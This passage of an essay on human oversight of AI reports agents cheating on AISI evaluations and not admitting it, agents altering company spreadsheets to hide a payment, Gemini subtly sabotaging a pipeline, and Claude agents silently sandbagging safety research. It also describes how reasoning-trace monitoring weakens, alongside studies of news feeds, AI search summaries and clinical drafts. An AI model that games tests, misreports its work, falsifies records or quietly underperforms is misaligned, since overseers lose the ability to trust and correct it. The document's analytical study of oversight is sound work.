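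Asking may work less well when the question is general. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests and then asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some said it was allowed, which AISI thinks could be a genuine misunderstanding of the rules. A factual question, such as "Did you search the web for the answer?", leaves less room for such a misunderstanding than asking whether anything improper happened. AISI did not report comparing the two kinds of question, so the contrast with the Gemini case is only suggestive.

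*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates of attempted cheating for five models over 475 runs each. They ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. At such rates, a random audit is far more dependable than a confession. Someone who read 20 random transcripts from the model that cheated least would have about an 80% chance of seeing at least one attempt. The true rates may be higher because AISI used an AI monitor to find the attempts, and it may have missed some. AISI also has people review the transcripts behind its published capability results, but evaluators under pressure may not have time to do this.

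Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, describes a December report that found OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If that is right, overseers will have fewer concealed shortcuts to find, but they cannot tell from a lower rate of cheating whether a model admits to the cases that remain.

Agents with permission to edit files can also change the records that others later check. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, a founder closing his company asked an agent to remove a spreadsheet line that recorded a $35,000 payment to himself. GPT-5.5 replaced it with a line about a general reserve. Across 20 runs per model, GPT-5.5 altered or created a misleading company record in 13, DeepSeek V4 in all 20, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. The agent was obeying the founder and concealed nothing from him,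 but an investor who didn't trust his summary and asked for the underlying spreadsheet would have received an edited one.

### Reasoning traces as a raw record

A reasoning trace can reveal a motive that a list of actions does not. An action log from the pipeline simulation would show that Gemini had created a data file, which a reader might mistake for a repair. In its trace, Gemini noted that cancelling the job would alert the team, and then wrote, "The key, then, is to intervene subtly." A reader of the trace would see that the file was not a repair.

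OpenAI research published in December 2025 tested reasoning traces more widely and found that reading them generally detected misbehaviour better than looking only at a model's actions and answers. Longer traces tended to reveal more. Earlier in 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues had recommended in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers invest in reading traces. They warned that some misbehaviour would still go unnoticed and that traces might become less informative.

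In AISI's cheating tests, traces often did not mention the cheating. Claude Opus 4.7 sets how much reasoning it writes for each action, and it rarely wrote any for actions that counted as cheating. In other cases, a model wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. A trace that doesn't mention misbehaviour is therefore much weaker evidence of good behaviour than a trace that mentions it is of misbehaviour.

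How much an overseer learns from a trace that doesn't mention cheating depends on how often an agent that cheats mentions it in the trace. Suppose an agent cheats in 10% of its runs and mentions the cheating in half of those traces. An overseer who reads a trace with no mention of cheating can lower her estimate that the agent cheated from 10% to about 5%. If the agent mentions cheating in only one in ten of those traces, she can lower her estimate only to about 9%.

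Traces are generally becoming less informative. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

One of these properties is that models need to write things down. AISI tested this with mathematics problems that models had to solve without written working. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas models tested earlier had managed only problems of up to about six minutes. When a model needed to write out its steps, a reader could follow much of its thinking. A model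 that can do 40 minutes' worth of work without writing it down can make many ordinary decisions without leaving any trace of them.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reached a similar figure with a broader set of tasks, including puzzles. It estimates that, without written reasoning, Astra succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person between eight minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly every task. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models might pass seven minutes by 2028.

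OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models which predict text better after their initial training can also do more reasoning without writing it down. Later training can give models more control over what their reasoning traces contain. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for how well a monitor would do, but concludes that traces will become less useful as models become more intelligent.

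OpenAI's documentation for its Astra model, quoted by the technology news site The Stack, describes shorter reasoning traces that "often omit or weaken the evidence the monitor needs". *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but this was not intentional. The cause makes little difference to an overseer, because the text is missing whether the model concealed its reasoning or didn't need to write it out.

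An overseer who cannot see a model's reasoning can still learn a lot from its actions. AISI considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. The overseer loses more when the actions look ordinary. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research in which monitoring could fail when the reasoning was the main clue that something had gone wrong.

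### What a complete transcript cannot show

Even a complete transcript of a model's actions, their results and its written reasoning, read in full, would omit whatever the model worked out internally. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 interviews with experts, treats a model's internal computations as a separate source of evidence from its written reasoning and its actions. The experts disagreed about whether future models would do all their reasoning internally, which would leave no reasoning in the transcript.

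She also could not be sure that the written reasons were the real ones. Lynch and colleagues are cautious about traces for this reason, and compare them with what the model does when they change the situation. In their experiment with the judges, a judge's written statement that the consequences of its label mattered would have been weak evidence alone, but the labels changed when they reversed the consequences. A transcript cannot provide that comparison because it records only one version of events.

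This makes it hard to tell a mistake from a deception. If the agent weakened the refund test and didn't report it, it may have been hiding a failure, or it may have misread what the test was for. The engineer should reject the change in either case, but she would need to know which happened before deciding whether to trust the agent with other work. She would learn more by running the task again with small changes, such as a clear instruction to leave the tests alone, than by rereading the log.

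A test transcript also doesn't establish how a model behaves when it believes the work is real. In 96% of runs of one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. It might have behaved the same way in ordinary use, but the transcripts alone cannot show whether it would have. Records from real work are better evidence, but they are harder to review because there are so many of them. Mills cites a researcher's view that agents generate more activity than people can realistically monitor without the help of more AI.

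Finally, a transcript records only what the agent sent and received. It could show that the agent sent 300 refunds and received 300 confirmations, but the engineer would have to check the bank's records to find out whether the customers got their money.

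## Field experiments with chronological news feeds

More people have probably been offered a chronological feed than any other raw view. The usual algorithmic feed ranks and filters posts from the accounts a person follows, and may add posts from other accounts. Two large experiments randomly assigned people to one feed or the other. They ran for weeks or months on people's own accounts, so they show better than the laboratory experiments what happens when people use a raw view in everyday life.

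### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election, while a control group kept the algorithmic feed. According to Prithvi Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), the researchers recruited participants in August 2020 through invitations at the top of American adults' feeds. Those who accepted could fill in five surveys and let the researchers track their online activity.

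People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms. They also liked, shared and commented less, and spent more time on TikTok and YouTube.

On both platforms, users with the chronological feed also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, the share from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. Facebook users saw less from sources that shared their politics (48.1% of content instead of 53.7%), but also slightly less from sources with opposing politics (18.7% instead of 20.7%), because more came from moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences. A raw view restores everything the filter removed, which may include content that was worth removing.

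These changes had no significant effect on polarisation, political knowledge or the other main attitudes that Guess and colleagues measured. The knowledge result is the most relevant to oversight. People saw more political content during an election campaign but did not learn detectably more about politics.

Several things could explain the lack of an effect on attitudes. *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* (Iyer and Schroeder, 2023) argues that settled political views rarely respond to a short change in one source of information while the others stay the same. The participants' friends still had algorithmic feeds, which could have influenced what those friends posted. Meta, which owns both platforms, also helped design the study. Michael Wagner, the academic who evaluated the collaboration, called the research rigorous but thought Meta's influence on the agenda had made the researchers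 less independent.

### X in 2023

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* without the platform's cooperation. In 2023, X let users choose between a chronological tab and an algorithmic one. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of the two tabs and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. Their main sample was 4,965 people in the United States who used X at least several times a month.

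Before the experiment, 1,206 of these people used the chronological feed and 3,759 used the algorithmic one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off. The table shows how each switch changed people's answers and behaviour, in percentage points, compared with people who kept their original feed.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
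|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had no positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. Switching it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current events, a small but clear effect. Switching it off moved people only 0.02 standard deviations, in the same direction. The second comparison included three times as many people, so a reversal as large as the original shift would almost certainly have been visible. Neither switch affected party loyalty or hostility between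 parties.

Guess and colleagues' experiment only switched the algorithm off. An experiment on X that did the same would have suggested that X's algorithm had no political effect. More generally, a curator may already have influenced people even if removing the curated view changes nothing.

The results are specific to X in 2023. A different algorithm might favour the other side or neither, and X could have changed its algorithm during the experiment without the researchers knowing.

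### Earlier selection in a chronological feed

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm's influence lasted partly through the accounts people chose to follow. The algorithmic feed contained more posts from political activists, and some users who saw them began to follow conservative activists. Posts from those accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so users keep seeing them after the algorithm is switched off.

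Some direct evidence came from a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts a participant would see on each tab. This let the researchers look at the chronological feed of someone who had spent seven weeks on the algorithmic one. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithm ended up with chronological feeds in which the share of posts by conservative accounts was nine percentage points higher. People who switched the algorithm off kept following much the same accounts.

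The evidence that this explains the asymmetry is weaker. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end of the study, and most of them had not started on the chronological feed. Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the researchers had to infer persistence from two different groups. People who chose the chronological feed may also have reacted differently to new content, perhaps because they cared more about controlling what they saw. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics did not remove the asymmetry, but it could not account for differences in personality. Opinions might also last regardless of what people read next.

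A feed with no ranking can still reflect earlier ranking. This part of the finding matters most for oversight, and it needs less support. Suppose an AI tool at the online shop spends six months recommending which services to log in detail, and the engineer accepts most of its suggestions. If she then turns the tool off and reads the logs herself, she will have full records from the services it considered important and very little from the rest. The refund service may be missing. She could discover this by comparing the logged services with a list of everything the shop runs, provided the tool didn't also write that list, but not by reading the logs more carefully.

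A simulation in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) illustrates the same limit. With a chronological feed, simulated users engaged less on average and spread their attention more evenly over the prominent accounts they followed. They could not discover new ones because the model showed them only accounts they had already reposted.

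### Uptake and defaults

Gauthier and colleagues provide one of the few figures for how many people choose a chronological feed. In their study, 24% of participants said they had used X's chronological feed before the experiment, and 76% said they had used the algorithmic one, which was the default. The participants were active users who belonged to a survey panel, so the share among all X users may be different.

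The two groups were fairly similar. In the chronological group, 63% had a college education and 73% used X for hard news, compared with 56% and 68% in the default group.

It is hard to tell how much of the 76% was due to the default, because some of these people may have preferred the algorithm and others may never have thought about the setting. Participants in Guess and colleagues' experiment used Facebook and Instagram much less with a chronological feed, which suggests that many people find it less appealing. A better test would randomize the default and leave everyone free to switch, but neither experiment did this.

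A little outside pressure seems to make a large difference to whether people keep to an assigned feed. Participants on X were paid and reminded twice, and 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. About half of the participants already used that feed, so the rate was probably lower among people who had to switch.

Regulators also lack good figures on how often people switch to feeds that do not use profiling. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that in August 2025 the European Commission was looking for outside experts to help it understand this.

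### Article 38 and unprofiled feeds

The Commission is interested in the answer because European law requires some platforms to offer such a feed. Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each of their recommendation systems must have at least one option that is not based on profiling, which roughly means using personal data to predict what someone will want to see. Article 27 requires that users can directly and easily reach the control for choosing between options from the part of the interface where the recommendations appear. EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, argues in a complaint about YouTube that platforms therefore may not make users search through settings for the control.

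Article 38 restricts the data a platform can use to select posts for someone, but still lets it select them. It could show everyone in a country the same popular videos, for example. TikTok responded to the law with what Tubefilter (2023) calls a "depersonalized" feed, in which TikTok still recommends the videos. A comparable tool for the engineer might show every developer the ten log entries that colleagues had opened most often. It would use no information about her, but it would almost certainly leave out the rewritten refund test.

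A chronological feed is one way to comply with Article 38, and it comes closer to a raw view, but the platform still decides which posts are eligible for it. Schroeder and Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for more than four years, point out that a chronological list of everything from every page, group and friend would be very different from a list of friends' original posts. In the first list, people who post constantly would crowd out the rest. They therefore think a comparison with "the chronological feed" means little unless researchers say what was in it.

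### Bits of Freedom v. Meta

A raw view is also less useful if the software keeps closing it. Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling but switched back to the profiled feed at the start of each session. EDRi's *Judge in the Bits of Freedom vs. Meta lawsuit* describes the unprofiled feed as hidden behind a logo, and people who chose it lost direct access to features such as messages. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta in 2025 to make users' choice of feed last.

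On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to keep Dutch users' choice of feed when they moved to another section or reopened the app, and to make the option easier to reach. According to Fabbri, the court found that having to choose again every time "leads to choice fatigue and an infringement of users' autonomy". The same problem could arise at work. If the engineer's dashboard always opens on the AI's summary, she has to switch to the log every day, even if she has firmly decided to read it.

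Meta said the changes would take six to twelve months. The appeal court suspended enforcement until the end of 2025, and Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling. According to Bits of Freedom's *Meta implements and appeals court orders*, Dutch users can now keep a chronological feed of posts only from accounts they follow.

In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (10 March 2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. The penalty is €100,000 for each day of non-compliance. Meta no longer contested in the appeal that it had broken the law, but it said that it still disagreed and would argue the point in full proceedings. The court rejected Bits of Freedom's complaint that a small downward arrow on Instagram did not make the option clear enough. It did not decide whether Meta could remove features from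 the alternative feed, because Bits of Freedom had made no claim based on that complaint.

Meta then took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will consider whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. Fabbri notes that if Meta wins, Dutch users may get the same version as the rest of the EU again. The case was still pending on 26 August 2026, when Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) reported that Meta now seemed to be complying with all the orders. The two sides were still discussing whether it had complied on time.

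Bits of Freedom found compliance difficult to check. Two months after many users had received the changes, at least 4% still had the old interface. Because Meta regularly tests different versions on different groups, volunteers who saw an unexpected screen could not tell whether it was a test, a bug or a breach of the order. An organisation that relies on a raw view would similarly need to check that each overseer has it.

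### Feed readers and assigned overseers

The 24% who chose X's chronological feed are a poor guide to how many overseers would open a log, because overseers, unlike people reading a feed, have a duty to look, and their employers can make the raw view the default. The high compliance among paid participants on X suggests that instructions and reminders could keep most overseers on the raw view. But people can stay on a feed without reading it closely, and the Berlin group's spacecraft operators missed errors even in readings they had opened.

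Neither experiment tested whether people noticed what the algorithm had left out. Neither had a planted fault for them to find or an agreed standard for what a feed should contain.

The experiment on X shows a way to use a raw view that depends less on an overseer's diligence. Gauthier and colleagues used the browser extension to compare what the same people would see on both tabs, using about 268,000 posts. News organisations accounted for 26.7% of posts in the chronological feeds but only 11.3% in the algorithmic ones. A user switching between tabs might have suspected this but could hardly have measured it. A company could similarly compare a sample of the records its AI tool shows to overseers with a sample of all the records, and count which kinds the tool tends to leave out. This could reveal that the tool usually leaves out changes to tests, though it would be unlikely to find a single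 rewritten refund test.

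## Usage records and surveys on opening the source

When an AI summary links to its sources, a reader can open the raw view with one click, and a browser can record whether they do. GitHub keeps no public record of who reads a diff, so some of the best data on how often people open a summary's sources comes from search engines and chatbots. But most people in this data are members of the public with little at stake. The evidence on professionals comes mainly from what they say they do.

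### Clicks on sources in Google's AI Overviews

Google shows an AI-generated summary, called an AI Overview, at the top of many search pages. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the March 2025 browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to install tracking software. These people made 91,121 visits to Google results pages, and about 18% of their searches produced an Overview. They clicked on a source cited in the Overview in about 1% of visits to pages with an Overview, probably fewer than 200 clicks in total.

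The researchers had to infer these clicks from the addresses people visited. On 10 and 11 April they collected the results page for every search and noted up to three sources from each Overview. They counted a click on a cited source if the next address the person had visited matched one of those noted.

This method could miss some clicks, because Google may have shown different sources in March and because a click on a fourth source, which readers could reach through a "Show all" button, would not count. It could also overcount, because the same page can appear in both the Overview and the ordinary results. But even if the true rate were three times as high, people would have opened a cited source in only 3% of visits.

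A low click rate may be reasonable, because many searches are trivial. If opening a source takes half a minute, it costs 50 cents at the value used earlier for the engineer's time. If one Overview in 20 is wrong and the source always reveals the error, checking is worthwhile only when a mistake would cost more than $10. It is therefore worthwhile for someone who wants to know whether two medicines are safe together, but not for someone who wants to know how long a film lasts. An overall rate of 1% doesn't show whether people click more often when a mistake would matter more.

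People also clicked on ordinary search results less often when there was an Overview, in 8% of visits with one and 15% of those without. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits with an Overview and 16% of those without. Overviews appear more often for longer searches and questions, which might need fewer clicks anyway, but both differences remained after the researchers adjusted for the wording of the search and individual habits.

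An experiment by Saharsh Agarwal (2026) provides better evidence that Overviews cause the drop. The researchers report in the economics publication ProMarket that over 1,000 people installed a browser extension that was randomly assigned to keep or remove Overviews for two weeks. When an Overview appeared, people clicked on 39.8% fewer unpaid links to other sites, and searches without any click rose by 34.5%. How often people searched did not change, so the summaries seem to have replaced some visits to other sites.

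Click records don't show what people read without leaving the results page. A searcher might compare the Overview with the short extracts below it, notice a contradiction and never click. *SearchLog* (2026) describes a browser extension meant to fill this gap in laboratory studies. It records clicks, other actions on the page and the text of AI summaries.

### References in chatbots

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) gave people a stronger reason to check references. They asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, without mentioning the references. The rates of hovering over and clicking on references were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% and 12%. Average satisfaction was mostly above four out of five, even for systems whose references the researchers had rated as less accurate.

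The researchers do not specify whether these are shares of references or of answers. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer, so clicking on 12% of them would mean opening about one source per answer. If 12% is the share of answers, the students judged most answers without opening any source. Some may already have known the answers, since one question was why leaves change colour in the fall. The study had only 12 students and used chatbots from July 2025, so it is better evidence that people can be satisfied without checking than of how often they check.

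An unopened link may still affect the reader. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes a large experiment in which references made people trust AI search results significantly more, even when the references were wrong or invented. The engineer might likewise find "All tests pass" in her morning report more convincing with a link to the log beside it, even if the log contains no test run. A link she never opens would then make the commission error more likely.

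### Summaries for academic readers

People searching for scholarly papers usually want the sources themselves. Schott, Silva and colleagues added an AI summary of the top five results to a social science search engine (*AI Overviews in Academic Search*, 2026). Thirty social scientists and students each did a ten-minute search with the summary and another without it. The page showed the first four lines, about half of the summary, and participants could expand it to see the rest. They expanded it an average of 0.97 times per search task and reworded their query more than four times. If each new wording produced a new summary, they expanded about one in five summaries.

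Here, participants ignored the rest of the summary, while the sources remained in full view below it. They opened 3.8 results on average with the summary and 4.7 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. One participant felt the summary was redundant because it would need checking anyway. The low expansion rate is therefore poor evidence that people neglect a raw view.

The layout also made omissions easier to spot. The researchers checked summaries for ten searches, and two left out at least one of the five results. A reader could notice this by comparing the summary with the list beneath it, but not if the page showed only the summary and its cited sources.

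Schott and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which Google's Overviews attracted attention but did not change how often people clicked on results. This conflicts with Agarwal's experiment, which is more informative about everyday searches because it recorded people's own browsing for two weeks.

Usage logs can also show whether people check more as they get used to a tool. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) analyses more than 200,000 queries to two tools from the Allen Institute for AI. ScholarQA writes a report with citations, and clicking one opens a card with an excerpt and a link to the paper. PaperFinder lists papers, with a short AI summary of why each is relevant.

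Between a user's first and fourth query, the rate of clicking on citations in ScholarQA rose by 27%, while clicks through to papers in PaperFinder, a tool from the same developer, fell by 24%. Haddad and colleagues think that ScholarQA users learned they could verify claims, and that PaperFinder users learned they could get enough from the list. Both figures are relative changes, so a 27% rise could mean going from 10% to 12.7%. A ScholarQA user who opens the citation card but not the paper sees only an excerpt that the tool selected.

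### Four ways to display sources

In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) randomly assigned 372 people to one of four displays of the same kind of source information. Participants wrote a short essay with a chatbot's help on a policy question, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care. They had to send the chatbot at least four messages and cite at least four sources.

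In the collapsible version, numbered badges marked the citations and a button revealed the list of sources. In the hover version, pointing at a badge displayed a card with the source's title, website and a short extract. The footer version put all the cards at the end of each answer, and the sidebar version put each card next to the passage that cited it. The table shows averages per person.

| Display | Sources opened | Seconds spent reading them | Citations in the essay |
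|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible | 4.5 | 69 | 5.4 |
| Sidebar | 2.6 | 52 | 5.5 |
| Footer | 2.2 | 41 | 5.5 |
| Hover | 1.2 | 23 | 5.4 |

People with the collapsible display opened nearly four times as many sources as those with the hover display and read them for three times as long. He and Liu suggest that deliberately expanding something commits people to reading it. A simpler explanation is that people with the collapsible display often had to click to find out what a source was, while those with the hover display could see an extract without clicking. The number of reading sessions matches the number of clicks on badges and cards, so the reading figures also seem to leave out anything people read by hovering. More clicks may therefore mean that the information was harder to reach, rather than that people checked more.

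Reading times also varied widely. In the collapsible group, the standard deviation was 136 seconds, about twice the average, so a minority of participants probably did most of the reading.

In all four groups, people cited more sources than they opened. With the hover display, their essays contained more than four citations for every source they opened. Requiring citations got people to cite sources but not to read beyond the extract. An organisation that asks overseers to link to log entries when they approve an agent's work might likewise get links to entries the overseers haven't opened.

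The sidebar had a different advantage. He and Liu used an AI to score the essays for critical thinking, including how well they combined evidence from several sources. People with the sidebar scored higher than those with the collapsible display when the chatbot gave more than roughly 20 citations over the whole conversation, and lower when it gave fewer. The type of display had no significant effect on trust. The researchers did not test whether any of the displays helped people notice a false or missing statement.

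### Evidence that unfolds in steps

*Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate design, first made public in 2025. When a reader clicks on a sentence in an AI answer, the tool splits it into separate claims. When she selects a claim, the tool shows how many passages in the answer's sources support or contradict it. She can read these passages and open any of them in the original paper, where the tool highlights the text and explains its relevance. If a passage cites another paper for its evidence, she can often open excerpts from that paper too.

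Fifteen graduate and medical students each spent ten minutes reviewing the evidence for one claim with this tool and ten minutes reviewing the evidence for another with a chatbot that could answer questions about the same papers. With the tool, they opened a median of 20 passages in the original papers. Kambhamettu and colleagues do not give a comparable count for the chatbot, so it is unclear how much the tool's design increased source reading.

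The new tool improved what people took from the sources. After each task, participants rewrote the claim from memory to fit the evidence. A grader who didn't know which tool they had used gave the rewritten claims an average score of 4.0 for the new tool and 2.9 for the chatbot. Participants also correctly answered 51% of questions about which evidence they had seen with the new tool, compared with 17% with the chatbot. This comparison is less fair because the researchers drew the questions from the new tool's list of evidence.

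The students opened far more sources than He and Liu's essay writers, but checking evidence was their whole task, and they had just watched a demonstration of how to do it. The researchers also prepared the papers in advance, since the software was too slow for ordinary use. The study therefore shows what motivated readers can do with a well-designed raw view, but not how many readers would use one unprompted.

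The tool searches all the sources the answer cites, which can reveal contradictory evidence that the cited sentence ignores. But it does not search beyond them, so if the AI left out every paper that disagreed, the tool would not show any disagreement.

### Clinicians who check AI drafts

Clinicians have stronger reasons to check an AI's work than people using a search engine. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed staff at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, between January and March 2026. Of the 126 respondents, 56 used tools such as ChatGPT at least weekly to help write clinical documents, mostly referral letters and discharge summaries. These 56 said they checked an average of 70% of outputs line by line before adding them to the record, and 36 of them had found at least one error that could have affected a patient's care.

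Those who trusted AI output more reported checking less of it, although the correlation was modest (−0.31). Those who had found a serious error reported checking 74% of outputs, compared with 64% for the rest. The Berlin experiments with simulated spacecraft make it plausible that finding an error leads people to check more, because the researchers decided who would experience a failure. But in the hospital, people could also have found more errors because they checked more drafts.

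The 70% figure is based on the clinicians' own estimates. They may not remember how often they check, and may prefer to report a number that sounds responsible. Fewer than half of the staff invited returned the questionnaire, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to respond. The survey also cannot show whether the checks caught the errors, or what happened to the other 30% of outputs, some of which may have been low-risk texts that the clinicians sensibly skimmed.

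The figure also doesn't show what people checked the drafts against. Reading every line for plausibility is much quicker than comparing it with the patient's record. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors took a median of seven minutes to read a simulated record of ten appointments. The Romanian clinicians estimated that AI saved them 26 minutes a day, which is less than four such readings would take. They may need less time for patients they have just treated, but more for a long hospital stay.

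### Omissions in clinical summaries

Reading a draft line by line also does little to catch omissions, so Stoiacovici and colleagues recommend checking drafts against the source record.

In *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026) analysed Reddit discussions among health workers. A rehabilitation clinician had started one of these discussions after receiving an AI-written discharge summary from another hospital. The summary listed the medicines the patient had started, but left out why the doctors had chosen an unusual combination of painkillers, whether the patient had had a seizure, and whether there was a plan to reduce the dose of an anticonvulsant.

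If the summary had stated the wrong dose, one look at the medication record could have exposed the error. The missing explanation was harder to deal with. The reader first had to know enough about the medicines to realise that there should have been a reason for the prescription. She then had to get that reason from the original notes or from someone who had treated the patient, because the medication record showed only what the patient had received.

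In another discussion, clinicians assessed a tool that linked each statement in its summary to the note it came from. Several said the links were what made the tool useful. One clinician, who always read the summary, checked details and added what was missing, estimated that the tool had at least halved the time the work took.

Atiku and colleagues' evidence about missing reasons comes mainly from one discussion, and they could not verify what people wrote. It explains how a reader can miss an omission, but not how often this happens.

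Human summaries also leave things out. In Shemtob and colleagues' study, GPT-4 and doctors summarized 70 simulated records, and other doctors rated the summaries without knowing who had written them. The raters scored GPT-4's summaries slightly lower overall (7.00 out of 10, compared with 7.39) but judged them less likely to omit something important. By contrast, Stoiacovici and colleagues cite a study of 100 hospital discharge summaries in which the AI's versions contained more errors than the human ones, mostly omissions. The results may differ because GPT-4's task in Shemtob and colleagues' study was to write only about 100 words from a short record. The raters in that study could judge omissions because they had the full record.

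### Recorded and reported checking

Clinicians report checking 70% of AI outputs, while people clicked on cited sources in 1% of their visits to pages with an Overview. This difference does not prove that clinicians exaggerate, because opening a web page is different from reading a draft line by line, and a discharge summary matters more than most searches. To find out whether self-reports are accurate, researchers would need to compare what people say they checked with what they actually checked, and none of these studies did that.

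If a hospital's record system logs which notes each clinician opens, the hospital could compare the notes a clinician opened before signing an AI draft with her own estimate of how often she checks. The log would undercount checking by clinicians who remembered the notes and overcount it when clinicians opened notes without taking them in, as some of the spacecraft operators did with their readings. The hospital would still learn more from the comparison than from either measure alone.

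Experiments can show whether a change in the interface causes people to open more sources, but the instructions participants receive may also lead them to open more. He and Liu required citations, and Kambhamettu and colleagues set aside ten minutes for checking a single claim. An engineer reading her morning report with other work to do has neither prompt. Usage logs are better evidence of what she might do unprompted, though they contain little information about her reasons.

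Clicks on cited sources are also a poor measure of whether people could find an omission, because the links lead only to what the summary mentions. Clicks on ordinary search results are a better measure, since those pages may contain something the Overview left out. When an Overview appeared, people clicked on ordinary results about eight times as often as on its cited sources. But Agarwal's experiment suggests that Overviews discourage these ordinary clicks, so a summary can make people less likely to visit the pages that would reveal what it omitted.

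## Incident reports in which summaries and scores looked normal

Usage records show how rarely people open a source, but not what they miss as a result. Incident reports provide some evidence of what they miss, because an organisation works out afterwards what its overseers could see at the time and what the underlying records contained. Much of the recent material comes from Anthropic, whose *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes several failures in the company's own safety work.

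### A decision in a shared notebook

One of these cases, which the essay *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* retells in detail, began as safety research. Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to find training data that would look harmless to a monitor but would make a model *misaligned*, meaning it would act against its developers' intentions. The agents shared a notebook and sent their datasets to a scoring program. The scores looked normal to the researchers, who rarely dealt with the agents directly and followed the project mainly through the scores, datasets and summaries.

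One agent had recorded in the notebook that it would do only part of the task, refining existing techniques but no longer looking for new ones. It accepted that the research was legitimate, but reasoned that it was in effect optimising data to get past safety monitoring. Later agents also stopped looking for new techniques and only refined existing ones.

No automated alarm went off, but three days later someone noticed that progress was slower than expected, opened the notebook and found that the decision had spread to several agents.

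The scores may well have been accurate. An agent that refines an old technique can still produce better datasets, and a score for each dataset cannot show that nobody is looking for new techniques. The researchers also had the datasets, but they would have had to compare many of them to notice that the techniques had stopped changing, whereas a single entry in the notebook explained this.

The agents had made the problem fairly easy to find by writing down the decision in a file that the researchers could open at any time. The Gemini agent, in contrast, concealed its interference in a staged test. The essay warns that such problems would be much harder to trace if agents stopped writing down their reasons or if fewer people took part in the research.

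Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this was probably a failure of process, perhaps combined with a lack of trust, and not of the model's values. Anthropic had asked Claude to invent new ways of corrupting models, which somebody could also use to do harm, and he doubts the company should want a model that always agrees to this. He thinks Claude should have refused openly, which it can do only if it is free to. It also worries him that the researchers took three days to find out.

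This is more convincing about the agents' motives than about their conduct. Most managers would expect an employee with the same objection to raise it with them, not just with colleagues. Mowshowitz himself accepts that the agents were *sandbagging*, or deliberately holding back effort, and that doing so silently could become dangerous. But a better process would have helped whatever their motives were. If the agents had been able to decline part of a task, or if someone had read the notebook for ten minutes each morning, the researchers would probably have known about the sandbagging within a day. Agents with worse motives could have produced the same scores, and might have kept their reasons out of the notebook.

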